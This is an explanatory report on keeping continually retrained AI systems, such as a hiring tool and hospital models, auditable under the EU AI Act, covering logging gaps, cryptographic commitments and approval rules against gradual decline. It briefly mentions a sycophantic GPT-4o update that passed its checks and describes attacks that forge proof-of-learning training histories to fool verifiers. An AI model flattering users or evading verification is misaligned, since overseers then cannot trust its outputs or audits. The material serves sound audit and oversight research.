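The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must foresee a change, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. The provider of the hiring tool could write, "We will retrain the model every month." Or it could promise to retrain the model on applications for the same kinds of job, and to withhold any version that shortlists men and women at rates more than five percentage points apart. Both statements cover retraining, but only the second sets limits that an examiner can check.

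FDA officials read a plan for future changes before they authorise it. For most stand-alone high-risk uses in Europe, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to read its list of future changes before the product goes on sale. An authority may examine the list later and disagree, but by then the provider may have released many versions.

The Commission must issue guidelines for companies on substantial modification, but *Article 96* of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, sets no deadline for them. It does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. The guidelines on substantial modification do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission first opened a consultation in May on which systems count as high-risk (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification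 of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026) and issued guidelines on transparency in July (Piñeiro, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, 2026).

A possible model is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in much the same way for the security of digital products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, recommends the European Commission's draft guidance on that law as an example of how to judge software updates. The draft's criteria include whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood of known ones, and it gives examples of updates that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission has since announced the finished guidance in *Commission publishes new guidance to support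 timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

### Can a provider foresee the changes?

The American and European rules are both based on the assumption that a company can foresee the range of future changes and test them one product at a time. CERRE's paper includes hypothetical cases that challenge both parts of this assumption. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, though the paper represents only the views of its author, Daniel Schnurr.

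In one case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers these changes together likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider of a high-risk system.

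The paper also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open.

The retailer might start using the tool for every vacancy, including those for accountants and managers. This looks like a new purpose if the provider assessed the tool for "entry-level retail roles". If the provider assessed it for "recruitment", the purpose is the same, but the provider should have tested it on accountants.

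Suppose the department retrains the model once a year on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but results may shift between groups of applicants. If the provider planned for retraining and set the five-point limit on the gap between men and women, a version that widens the gap from three points to four stays within the plan, but one that widens it to seven does not. Someone has to measure the gap to know whether a new version is within the limit.

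The department uses controls supplied by the vendor to change how much each qualification counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor obviously expected customers to use these controls, but it may not have tested every combination of settings. It could avoid this problem by restricting the controls to the range it tested. Otherwise, it is hard to see what its assessment covers.

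**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose language model inside the tool with a newer one, and the accuracy of the tool's predictions changes markedly. A vendor can easily foresee the replacement but not how a model that does not yet exist will behave, so it can only specify the tests that any successor must pass. Such tests cover faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its checks because none of them measured sycophancy.

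Foresight fails most clearly when a vendor replaces the model. A plan can describe a new training set or scanner in advance, precisely enough to test. For a new general-purpose model, the vendor can state in the plan that something will change and how it will check for problems, but not what the change will be. The FDA prefers plans that cover a few specific changes, which avoids most of this uncertainty but leads to more submissions. The European definition has no such restriction.

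CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broader one requires more testing at the start but fewer reassessments later. Providers that assess themselves may be tempted to describe the purpose broadly and test it narrowly, and the guidelines will have to address that. CERRE wants the guidelines to include criteria, a typology of changes, and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. It also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products.

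Many routine updates can add up to a large change. If each monthly retraining widens the gap between men and women by half a point, each change looks minor, but after a year the gap has grown by six points. CERRE suggests that a periodic check could catch small updates that have together become substantial, but warns about the extra burden. Comparing every version with the original, as the FDA recommends, would catch the same problem and add little work for a provider that already tests each version.

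Some systems have no initial assessment to compare a change with. In another of CERRE's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin to ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. The assistant may now have a high-risk use, even though nobody changed the software or decided to use it for hiring. CERRE considers it unclear whether the company has become a provider. If the assistant were an agent that chose its own steps, even the employees might not know that it had started comparing candidates. Nobody has written a change control plan for either case.

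### Can each product be tested alone?

CERRE's hospital case concerns a change that the provider did foresee and carried out correctly. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and each has passed its own conformity assessment:

| System | Task | What it takes from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic during surgery | A's risk rating |
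| C | Warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates | A's risk class, which sets how sensitive the alarm is |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate that a patient will deteriorate |

A's provider recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared the change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

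CERRE gives no figures, but an example shows how the improvement could do harm. Suppose A classes patients as high-risk if their risk of dying or having a major complication is 10% or more. The old version overestimated an 80-year-old woman's risk at 12%. The new version's estimate of 8% is more accurate, but it moves her to the low-risk class, for which C uses a less sensitive alarm to spare the nurses false alarms.

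C's vendor had tested that less sensitive alarm on mostly younger patients, whom the old version of A had rated low-risk. If elderly patients show different warning signs, C may now alert the nurses too late. B may also treat the woman less cautiously during surgery, and D may assign her intensive-care bed to someone else. She may be in more danger than before, even though A has become more accurate and B, C and D have not changed.

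No change in this chain would clearly trigger a new assessment. A's change was planned, and the other three systems have not changed. The FDA's impact assessment might not reveal the problem either. It requires a maker to consider how a change affects the rest of its own device, but A's maker may not know that another company's alarm uses its scores.

The AI Act's monitoring duties help somewhat. When a provider monitors a high-risk system after sale, it must, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. C's vendor can do this only if it learns that A has changed, and CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in a chain should notify one another. Even with notice, the vendor might not see the harm until late alarms had accumulated.

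The hospital is better placed to find the problem beforehand because it is the only organisation that sees the whole chain. It could run past patients' records through all four systems, first with the old version of A and then with the new one, and look for patients whose alarms or doses changed. It would need a test copy of each product, staff to examine the differences, and the right to delay A's update until it had finished. A hospital that receives updates automatically may not have that right.

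## Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

A hospital can run past cases through the old and new versions of a model only if somebody kept the cases and both versions. An auditor investigating a single decision also depends on such records. A practical test of auditability is whether an outsider could establish, a year after a decision, which version of the system made it, what input it used, how that version had been trained, and whether it met the rule in force at the time.

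### The records behind each answer

To show which version of the hiring tool made a decision, a log entry needs the product name, an identifier unique to one set of parameters, and the settings in use at the time, such as the employer's threshold for an interview.

The log should contain the application as the tool received it and the tool's output. If the tool looked something up, such as a job description or its notes on a manager's preferences, the log should also contain the text it retrieved. A link is not enough, because somebody may have edited the document since.

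Training-data lineage records which applications and ratings were used to train a model version, where they came from, who corrected or removed any of them, and which earlier version the training started from. To judge whether the version met the rules, the auditor also needs its test results, the pass marks, and a record of who approved the release and when. Rules change, so the file should include the standards and internal limits that applied at the time.

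### What EU law requires

*Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its day-to-day operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. For a hiring tool, the provider decides which events are relevant.

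Articles 19 and 26 of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, require both providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other law, especially data protection law, can set a different one. The duty covers only the logs each company controls, so if a third company runs the servers and holds the logs, the provider and the employer might both have no duty to keep them.

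A provider that deletes its logs after six months fails the one-year test but may not be breaking the law, though an authority could argue that hiring disputes call for a longer period. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, counted from when the system enters the market, not from the release of each version. If the hiring tool went on sale in January 2028 and stayed legally the same system, the provider might have to keep the documents on a version released in December 2036 only until January 2038.

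| Record | Closest EU duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Article 12 logs | No express duty to log either for a hiring tool |
| Version identity | Technical documentation names the system's version | No express duty to put the version in each log entry |
| Settings and instructions | Technical documentation and instructions for use | No express duty to log the deployer's settings for each decision |
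| Retrieved material | Article 12, if the provider considers it relevant | No express duty to save the text |
| Training-data lineage | Technical documentation describes the data and their origin | No express duty to list the cases behind each retrained version |
| Test results and approvals | Signed test reports; changes approved by an outside assessment body | Providers that assess themselves have no outside approval to file |

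The most serious gap is the missing link between records. The provider may have a complete file on the February version and the employer a log of a February decision, with nothing to connect the two. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, lists logs without version information as a fault. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also treats version control and the lineage of models and data as part of record-keeping, but takes the details from international standards. The Act's preamble goes further than Article 12. A passage in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) calls for information on the data and on the processes for training, testing and validation. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself.

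In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) holds that the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The duty to keep the logs that could support an explanation begins sixteen months after that date.

### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards may fill some of the gaps. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, while the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June 2026. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave providers six months before the high-risk duties begin.

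The European draft comes close to requiring records to identify a system's version. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs to verify that it matched the version placed on the market. If a tool changes every month, somebody still has to decide whether that means the original version or the latest one. The draft also says that if harm is irreversible, providers must keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. A rejected job applicant could argue that missing out on the job is irreversible harm.

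VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, lists error details, recovery steps, timestamps and component identifiers among the items that the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 requires in a log. A component identifier could show the exact model version if the provider designed it to. According to the draft, however, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

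### What developers log in practice

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. The researchers collected 2,937 lines of code that write to a log and classified a random sample of 340 by what each line recorded.

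Of the sampled lines, 73.2% recorded no measurement and mostly produced general or debugging messages. Another 14.1% recorded training settings, 5.0% performance and 4.4% the model's parameters. Developers calculated fairness measures but did not log them. One credit-risk project, for example, saved them in a separate data file.

The researchers also wrote to 2,735 contributors, of whom 22 replied. Twenty said they recorded standard performance measures, and none recorded whether similar individuals received similar treatment. Yet 21 of the 22 agreed that logging for fairness was vital to an audit.

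A survey with a response rate of 0.8% can't show what developers in general think. The code sample is better evidence, though public projects may differ from commercial systems. It counts lines of code rather than log entries, and a single line can write a million entries. A debugging message can also help an auditor, for instance by showing that the tool crashed halfway through a batch. Still, the sampled projects already used libraries for responsible AI, so ordinary projects may well log less of what an auditor needs.

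A company can start logging with little work. At one company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), two developers set up a logging system in about 32 person-hours. It recorded calls to the language model but identified only the customer organisation, so an auditor could not tell which employee had checked an output. Identifying individuals would have required redesigning the login system and might have raised privacy concerns.

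In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found widespread record-keeping, along with resistance from employees. That resistance can also affect decisions. For example, recruiters may overrule a hiring tool less often if they know their names are logged each time they do.

### How much storage the hiring tool needs

Suppose the tool handles 50,000 applications a month and the provider saves 200 kilobytes for each, including the CV, output and settings. The tool uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Recruiters rate another 5,000 applicants every month, and the provider adds these cases to the training data. All these figures are assumptions.

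| Record | Each month | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and log entries | 10 GB | 1,200 GB |
| Model versions | 14 GB | 1,680 GB |
| Lists of training cases | Up to 0.01 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Test results and approvals | 0.01 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Total | About 24 GB | About 2,900 GB |

One large hard disk could hold the whole archive. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the archive would cost about $58 a month by the end of the tenth year. The six months of logs that the AI Act requires at minimum would take 60 GB.

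The lists of training cases stay small because they only point to applications already in the archive. If the provider instead saved a full copy of the training data with each version, the first copy would take 1 GB, the second 2 GB and the last 120 GB, for a total of 7,260 GB.

Larger models cost more to store. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB, so storing ten years of monthly versions would cost about $4,800 a month, though the provider could reduce this by saving only what each retraining changed. A provider that rents its model from another company may be unable to copy the parameters at all.

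Cost hardly justifies keeping no records for a tool of this size. Privacy is a stronger objection, because the archive would contain six million applications, mostly from people the employer never hired. The provider could keep applications only while somebody can still challenge the decision, and keep the model versions for longer. Two years of applications would take up 240 GB.

### Why complete records may not be enough

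An auditor might check the model's lineage by training it again from the saved data. The result may differ slightly even with the same data, program and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. On a machine that keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) − 1000 gives 0, but (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 gives 0.4. Chips that do thousands of additions at once don't always do them in the same order, and the differences can grow over many training steps. The provider therefore has to save the model's parameters as well as the data, program and seed.

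Replaying a decision can be inexact for a similar reason. Mahale notes that the way a server groups requests limits exact replay more than the random seed does. For agents, the log should also include the random choices at each step. Mahale gives the example of a four-step agent whose outcome depends on a retrieval but not on the first step. If an analyst redraws the first step and lets the later steps run with fresh randomness, the average outcome falls by 0.5, exactly as much as when the analyst redraws the retrieval. If the later steps reuse their original random draws, the first step correctly shows no effect. Even then, the retrieval shows no effect in about one run in ten, although it did influence the outcome.

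*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, no single log captures the complete decision.

Privacy law can leave gaps in the lineage. If a former applicant exercises her right to have her data erased, the provider can no longer show an auditor the full training set, and the auditor can't easily tell a lawful deletion from one that merely suits the provider. The provider can at least record the removal, its date and its legal ground.

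The organisation under audit usually controls the logs, so it could delete an awkward entry or write a false one. *Right to History* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent runs on a person's own computer and that person is provider, deployer and overseer. The paper argues for records that reveal any tampering.

An accurate log can still leave out necessary detail. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can technically meet the logging duty but fail to support human oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve", but not whether she had the information or authority to do anything else.

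### Committing to a version

A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix the contents of a version without publishing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one parameter changes the fingerprint, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that has the same one. For the hiring tool, it could work like this:

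1. Before release, the provider puts the parameters, program, settings and test report into one file, adds a long random number, and computes the fingerprint.
2. It sends the fingerprint to a regulator or another outside body, which records the date.
3. The logging software adds the fingerprint to every log entry, together with a fingerprint of the previous entry.
4. A year later, the provider gives the auditor the file, and the auditor computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

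The random number stops outsiders from working out the contents of a small file by checking guesses against the fingerprint. Because the entries are linked, an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprints after it. The provider could recompute the whole chain to hide a change, so it also has to send the latest fingerprint to the outside body at regular intervals.

This procedure proves that the file existed on a certain date and has not changed since. It doesn't preserve the file, so a provider that [has overwritten its parameters](#) has a fingerprint but no file to check against it.

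The provider could also run one version and log the fingerprint of another. The auditor can test for this by running a sample of logged applications through the saved version and checking whether the scores match.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

A commitment can't show that a model was trained on the data its provider names. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. During training, the provider saves the parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in each interval. A verifier picks some of these intervals, typically those with the largest changes, repeats the training from the parameters saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to those saved at the end. The check has to allow small differences because repeating the training doesn't give exactly the same result.

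Attackers can exploit that tolerance. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues constructed false training histories for finished models by slightly altering the supposed training data, so that each step the verifier repeated ended close enough to the next saved point. This took less computation than real training. Fang and colleagues found in 2023 that a verifier could defeat these earlier attacks by changing its settings, but they then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

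An auditor can still use the saved points to catch careless record-keeping, but can't rely on them to catch someone determined to cheat. The method also requires the verifier to see the training data and parameters, which a provider may refuse to share.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out three properties such a proof needs. An honest provider can always convince the auditor, a provider that convinces the auditor must have a model that fits the statement, and the auditor learns nothing else.

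Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain the mechanism. The provider's software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, which they write as

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

For the two-parameter hiring tool, *x* is the application, *w* the secret parameters and *y* the score. The software produces a proof that the provider knows values of *w* that give this score. If the proof also ties *w* to the fingerprint of the February version, the auditor knows that this version gives the application that score. Neural networks also use steps that are neither addition nor multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For these steps, the proof shows that each input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs.

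The proof hides only what can't be worked out from the public values. With a model this small, a single application and its score can reveal a parameter, as the February log entry did.

A provider could also prove that a version shortlists men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other on a set of test applications. The proof would be valid even if the provider had picked applications that made the tool look good, so the auditor should choose the test cases after the provider has committed to the version. No proof can determine whether five points is the right limit, or whether a level of accuracy is "appropriate" under the AI Act.

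Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand. For a constant stream of decisions, they describe a less demanding method, Immaculate, which produces full proofs for only a random sample. Suppose the hiring tool's provider secretly used an unapproved version for 500 of its 50,000 monthly decisions. If each decision had a 1% chance of selection, the sample would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the provider used the unapproved version for only one applicant, it would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

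Proving how a provider trained a model is much harder than proving a single use of it. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as orders of magnitude more complex, and names Kaizen as an attempt to make such proofs practical. In 2024, Kaizen's developers reported about 15 minutes of proof work for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a training run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, during which the hiring tool's provider would have released three more versions.

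## Measuring performance when both model and data change

A complete record of every version and its test score can still mislead if the test changed along with the model. Providers have good reasons to update the test as well as the model, since an old test set goes out of date and becomes less reliable with reuse. But when a new model gets a higher score on a new test, the model may have improved or the test may have become easier.

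### A better model or an easier test

In April 2026 Burgon and colleagues proposed three measures that help separate these explanations. They write S(M|D) for the score of model M on dataset D:

- learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)
- potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)
- retention = a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier datasets

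Learning compares the two models on the same cases. Potential measures how much harder the new cases are for the old model, which is roughly how much performance an update could recover. In one example, the scores of two products both rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old data | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Old model, new data | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New model, new data | 0.8 | 0.8 |
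| Learning | 0 | 0.2 |
| Potential | −0.2 | 0 |

In case A, the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, so the score rose because the test became easier, not because of the update. In case B, the whole gain comes from the model. Learning minus potential always equals the change in the headline score, so the score falls whenever learning is smaller than potential.

Retention gives recent datasets more weight. In the researchers' version, each dataset counts for about 61% as much as the next newer one. Suppose a new model scores 0.85 on the most recent earlier dataset, 0.80 on the one before and 0.60 on the oldest. Its retention is 0.79, which looks respectable even though the model does badly on the oldest cases. If people like those in the oldest dataset still use the product, the provider should report the separate scores too. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026)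 warn of such "silent regressions" in medical language models.

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on models that classified chest X-rays. The first version and each of four updates had its own data, with 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing. Half the patients in each set had the disease. They changed the mix of image archives and X-ray equipment from one step to the next and repeated each experiment 25 times. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it would rate a patient with the disease above one without it.

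When one population gradually replaced another, potential peaked at the first update, when the new population appeared. Learning followed it closely, and the score stayed fairly stable. The researchers then froze all but the last layer of the network, which limited what it could learn. Learning never reached potential, and the score declined over the four updates. Retention remained good, so the model had failed to adapt rather than forgotten its earlier training. In a third experiment with three populations, the score was highest at the second update, where potential was lowest. That score was probably due more to easier patients than to a better model.

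These changes were deliberately gradual, and the share of patients with the disease never varied, so the design could not reproduce the growing overestimates of risk in the American veterans' hospitals.

### Gradual decline through repeated approval

An update can be slightly worse than the version it replaces and still deserve approval, for example because it costs less to run or needs fewer measurements. But small permitted losses add up, as with the disease detector that could fall from 90% to 80% in five updates. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", which can happen over a series of trials when each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one.

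Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. A developer proposed updates that alternated between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points while raising specificity by 1.25, and the reverse. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved. When each update was compared only with the version in use, about nine passed. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 in the original to 0.715, and specificity fell by a similar amount.

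Comparing every update with the original version, as the FDA recommends for change control plans, kept both measures near 0.78. However, once the product has improved, this rule can approve updates that are worse than the current version. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Under this rule, the product lost much of what it had gained and ended at 0.749 on both measures. It ended at 0.799 under a rule that compared each update with every previously approved version.

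The stricter rule delays good updates. When the developer kept retraining on a growing body of data, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under this rule, compared with 0.922 if every update went into use immediately. The final versions were almost equally good, so the lower sensitivity affected patients examined in the meantime. The provider also has to keep old versions working and run them on new cases, which may be impossible if a new version uses a measurement that nobody used to take.

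All these rules work best when conditions are stable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual protection against bio-creep holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which two versions alternated as the better one, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a product that never changed. They suggest that experts could review a product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

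### How much proof an update needs

A regulator also has to decide what happens when evidence is limited. A lenient rule allows an update unless tests detect harm, while a strict rule allows it only if tests show that any loss is within a set tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules in a simulation with 32 groups of cases and 512 tests per group. In one group, the loss was 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02. The lenient rule allowed this harmful update in 99.7% of trials, and the strict rule allowed it in 2.6%.

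Under the lenient rule, a provider can improve its chances by testing less, because a small test rarely detects anything. The strict rule can block good updates when there is too little data. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to real images of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time.

Mistakes also add up over many updates. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, and a provider submits a bad one every month. The chance that at least one gets through is 46% after a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 99.8% after ten years. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, deal with this by dividing one lifetime error budget among all updates. Leaving aside a small reserve, update number *r* may have an error probability of

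6δ ÷ (π²*r*²)

where δ is the whole budget. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed δ, however many updates follow. With a budget of 5%, the first update gets 3% and the 120th about 0.0002%.

The later tests need fewer extra trials than these percentages suggest. Under the 3/*n* rule, about 3/*p* trials without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below *p*. With the shrinking budget, the first update needs about 3.5/*p* such trials and the 120th about 13/*p*, which is less than four times as many.

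The chance of error also grows within a single test if somebody keeps checking the results and stops when they are favourable. Sun and colleagues had an AI system decide whether a company should launch a new product feature after a 14-day trial. One proposed update checked the results every day instead of only at the end, which raised the rate of unjustified launches to 17%, against a target of 5%.

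A group-sequential test fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and divides the permitted error among them. For example, five looks with a 1% error limit each keep the total within 5%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a newer kind of test that needs no schedule. Its error limit holds at every moment, so a provider can watch the results continuously and stop once the evidence is sufficient. Experts label only the cases on which the old and new models disagree. Among updates that needed labels, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 if experts labelled every sampled case.

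A certificate that compares a new model with its predecessor shows only that the new model is not worse by more than a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 per update, performance can still fall by almost 0.10 over ten certified updates, so the provider also needs to compare the new model with an older version.

### Wearing out a test set

Providers are tempted to keep reusing the same test set because comparisons are simplest when the test set never changes, and new expert-labelled cases are expensive. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploited this reuse by trying 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, but could keep moving in any direction that passed.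 In 75% of runs, the test approved at least one worse model. By the end, it indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

A fresh test set for every version prevents this. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number of labelled cases this takes:

*T* × ln(2*T*/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

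Here *T* is the number of versions, ε the margin of error and δ the accepted chance that any result falls outside that margin. With a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it, testing one version takes about 18,400 cases, and testing twelve monthly versions takes about 370,000 in total.

The alternative is to reuse the test set but limit what developers learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed this approach in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A method called REUSE reports only whether a version passed and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested it on software that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 30 runs, a language model proposed changes over 200 rounds, and every round used the same 2,000 test cases.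 Simply accepting the best-scoring change led to 13 updates per run, about a fifth of which brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about three per run, all of them real improvements, and accuracy improved by almost the same amount, about seven percentage points.

Test sets often remain useful under repeated use for longer than theory predicts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that popular benchmarks remained useful after years of reuse, and attributes this partly to successive models making similar predictions. Small gains are the most likely to be false. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates accepted because they scored higher on the data used to choose them. Of those with a gain of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% did not improve performance on new data, depending on the collection of datasets. For gains above two points, the share was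 4% or less. A provider that retrains every month and announces a small gain each time should therefore expect some of those gains not to hold on new data.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Scoring a model requires the right answer for each test case. Feng, Emerson and Simon discuss a blood test for cancer, where the right answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A company that updated the test monthly would have made 30 updates by the time it had full results for the first version. It might never get unbiased results, because a positive test changes what patients and doctors do next.

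Some checks don't need outcomes. If the old and new versions of a model give different answers in 0.5% of cases, their accuracy cannot differ by more than half a percentage point, whatever the right answers are. Balachandran uses this bound to approve many harmless updates without any labels. The bound shows only that the new version is about as accurate as the old one, which may have become inaccurate.

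When experts can check only some cases, the provider has to choose them without looking at how they turned out. If an employer reviewed only the rejections that drew complaints, it would get a distorted error rate. For the hiring tool, even a fair sample of interview ratings leaves out applicants who were never interviewed.

### When decisions shape the next training data

Missing outcomes do more damage when the provider retrains the tool on only the outcomes that were recorded. Suppose 40% of applicants with a certificate would do well in an interview, and so would 40% of those without one. The first training data include only a few uncertified people, and by chance only 30% of them did well. The tool ranks uncertified applicants lower and the employer stops interviewing them. The employer then collects no new ratings for this group, so monthly retraining doesn't correct the 30% estimate.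 The test data also come from interviews, so accuracy looks fine, and neither the learning nor the potential measure would reveal the problem.

The same kind of loop can make a correct model wrong. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of an emergency. Doctors treat them early, and only 10% have an emergency. A model retrained on these results learns that the group is at low risk, and doctors who trust it may stop the treatment that kept the patients well. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

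One remedy is a hold-out group whose treatment the model does not influence. Doctors receive no risk scores for these patients, who can still get every treatment, and the provider retrains the model only on their results (*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, 2024). These patients miss any benefit of the scores. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) accepts that this looks ethically doubtful, but argues that there is often no workable alternative and that without a hold-out group the scores eventually get worse for everyone.

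Hiring is an easier case because the employer could interview a small random sample of applicants regardless of ranking, giving some people a chance they would not otherwise have had. If 200 of the 5,000 monthly interviews went to randomly chosen applicants, the provider would get ratings for the kinds of people the tool rejects, though the employer would have to conduct some less promising interviews.

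Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to prevent biased outputs from feeding into later inputs, or to make this as unlikely as they can. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of the Act's rules on discrimination, stresses that this duty covers only systems that keep learning.

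The provider of the hiring tool might therefore claim that its tool does not learn in use, because engineers retrain it elsewhere and install a finished version. This reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since the loop is the same wherever the retraining happens. It would also make it hard for the provider to rely on Article 43(4), which exempts planned changes from a new assessment if the system continues to learn.

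Passing a performance test does not show that a provider has dealt with feedback. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit system that proposes changes to itself and adopts them only if they pass checks that the system has not become worse. The paper offers those checks as evidence for Article 15, but calls its own experiment a weak test. It also acknowledges that the design has no way to monitor bias, because the test data contain no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity.

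### Limits on cumulative harm

Several 2026 proposals try to limit what can go wrong over a system's whole life. Sun, Zeng and Wang's method, continual validation, tests every proposed version on newly simulated data before release. They tried it on two AI systems that analyse data: the one that decided on product launches and another that judged whether two medicines deliver the same amount of drug to the body. A language model proposed ten successive updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, the false positive rate reached 18.3% for launches and 9.8% for medicines. With validation, no released version exceeded 4.5%, and the systems kept most of the improvement that valid updates could have brought.

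The method works there because a computer can generate studies with a known right answer. Nobody can simulate job applicants well enough to know which ones the employer should have hired. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which also spreads one error budget over all updates, states the general limit: its guarantee does not prove that the test measures the ability that matters in practice, or that the test cases resemble real use.

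REUSE keeps a running total of improvement. Each time it accepts an update, it adds the smallest gain the evidence supports, so an auditor can see how much better the current version is than the first. This deals with bio-creep more directly than a series of separate passes.

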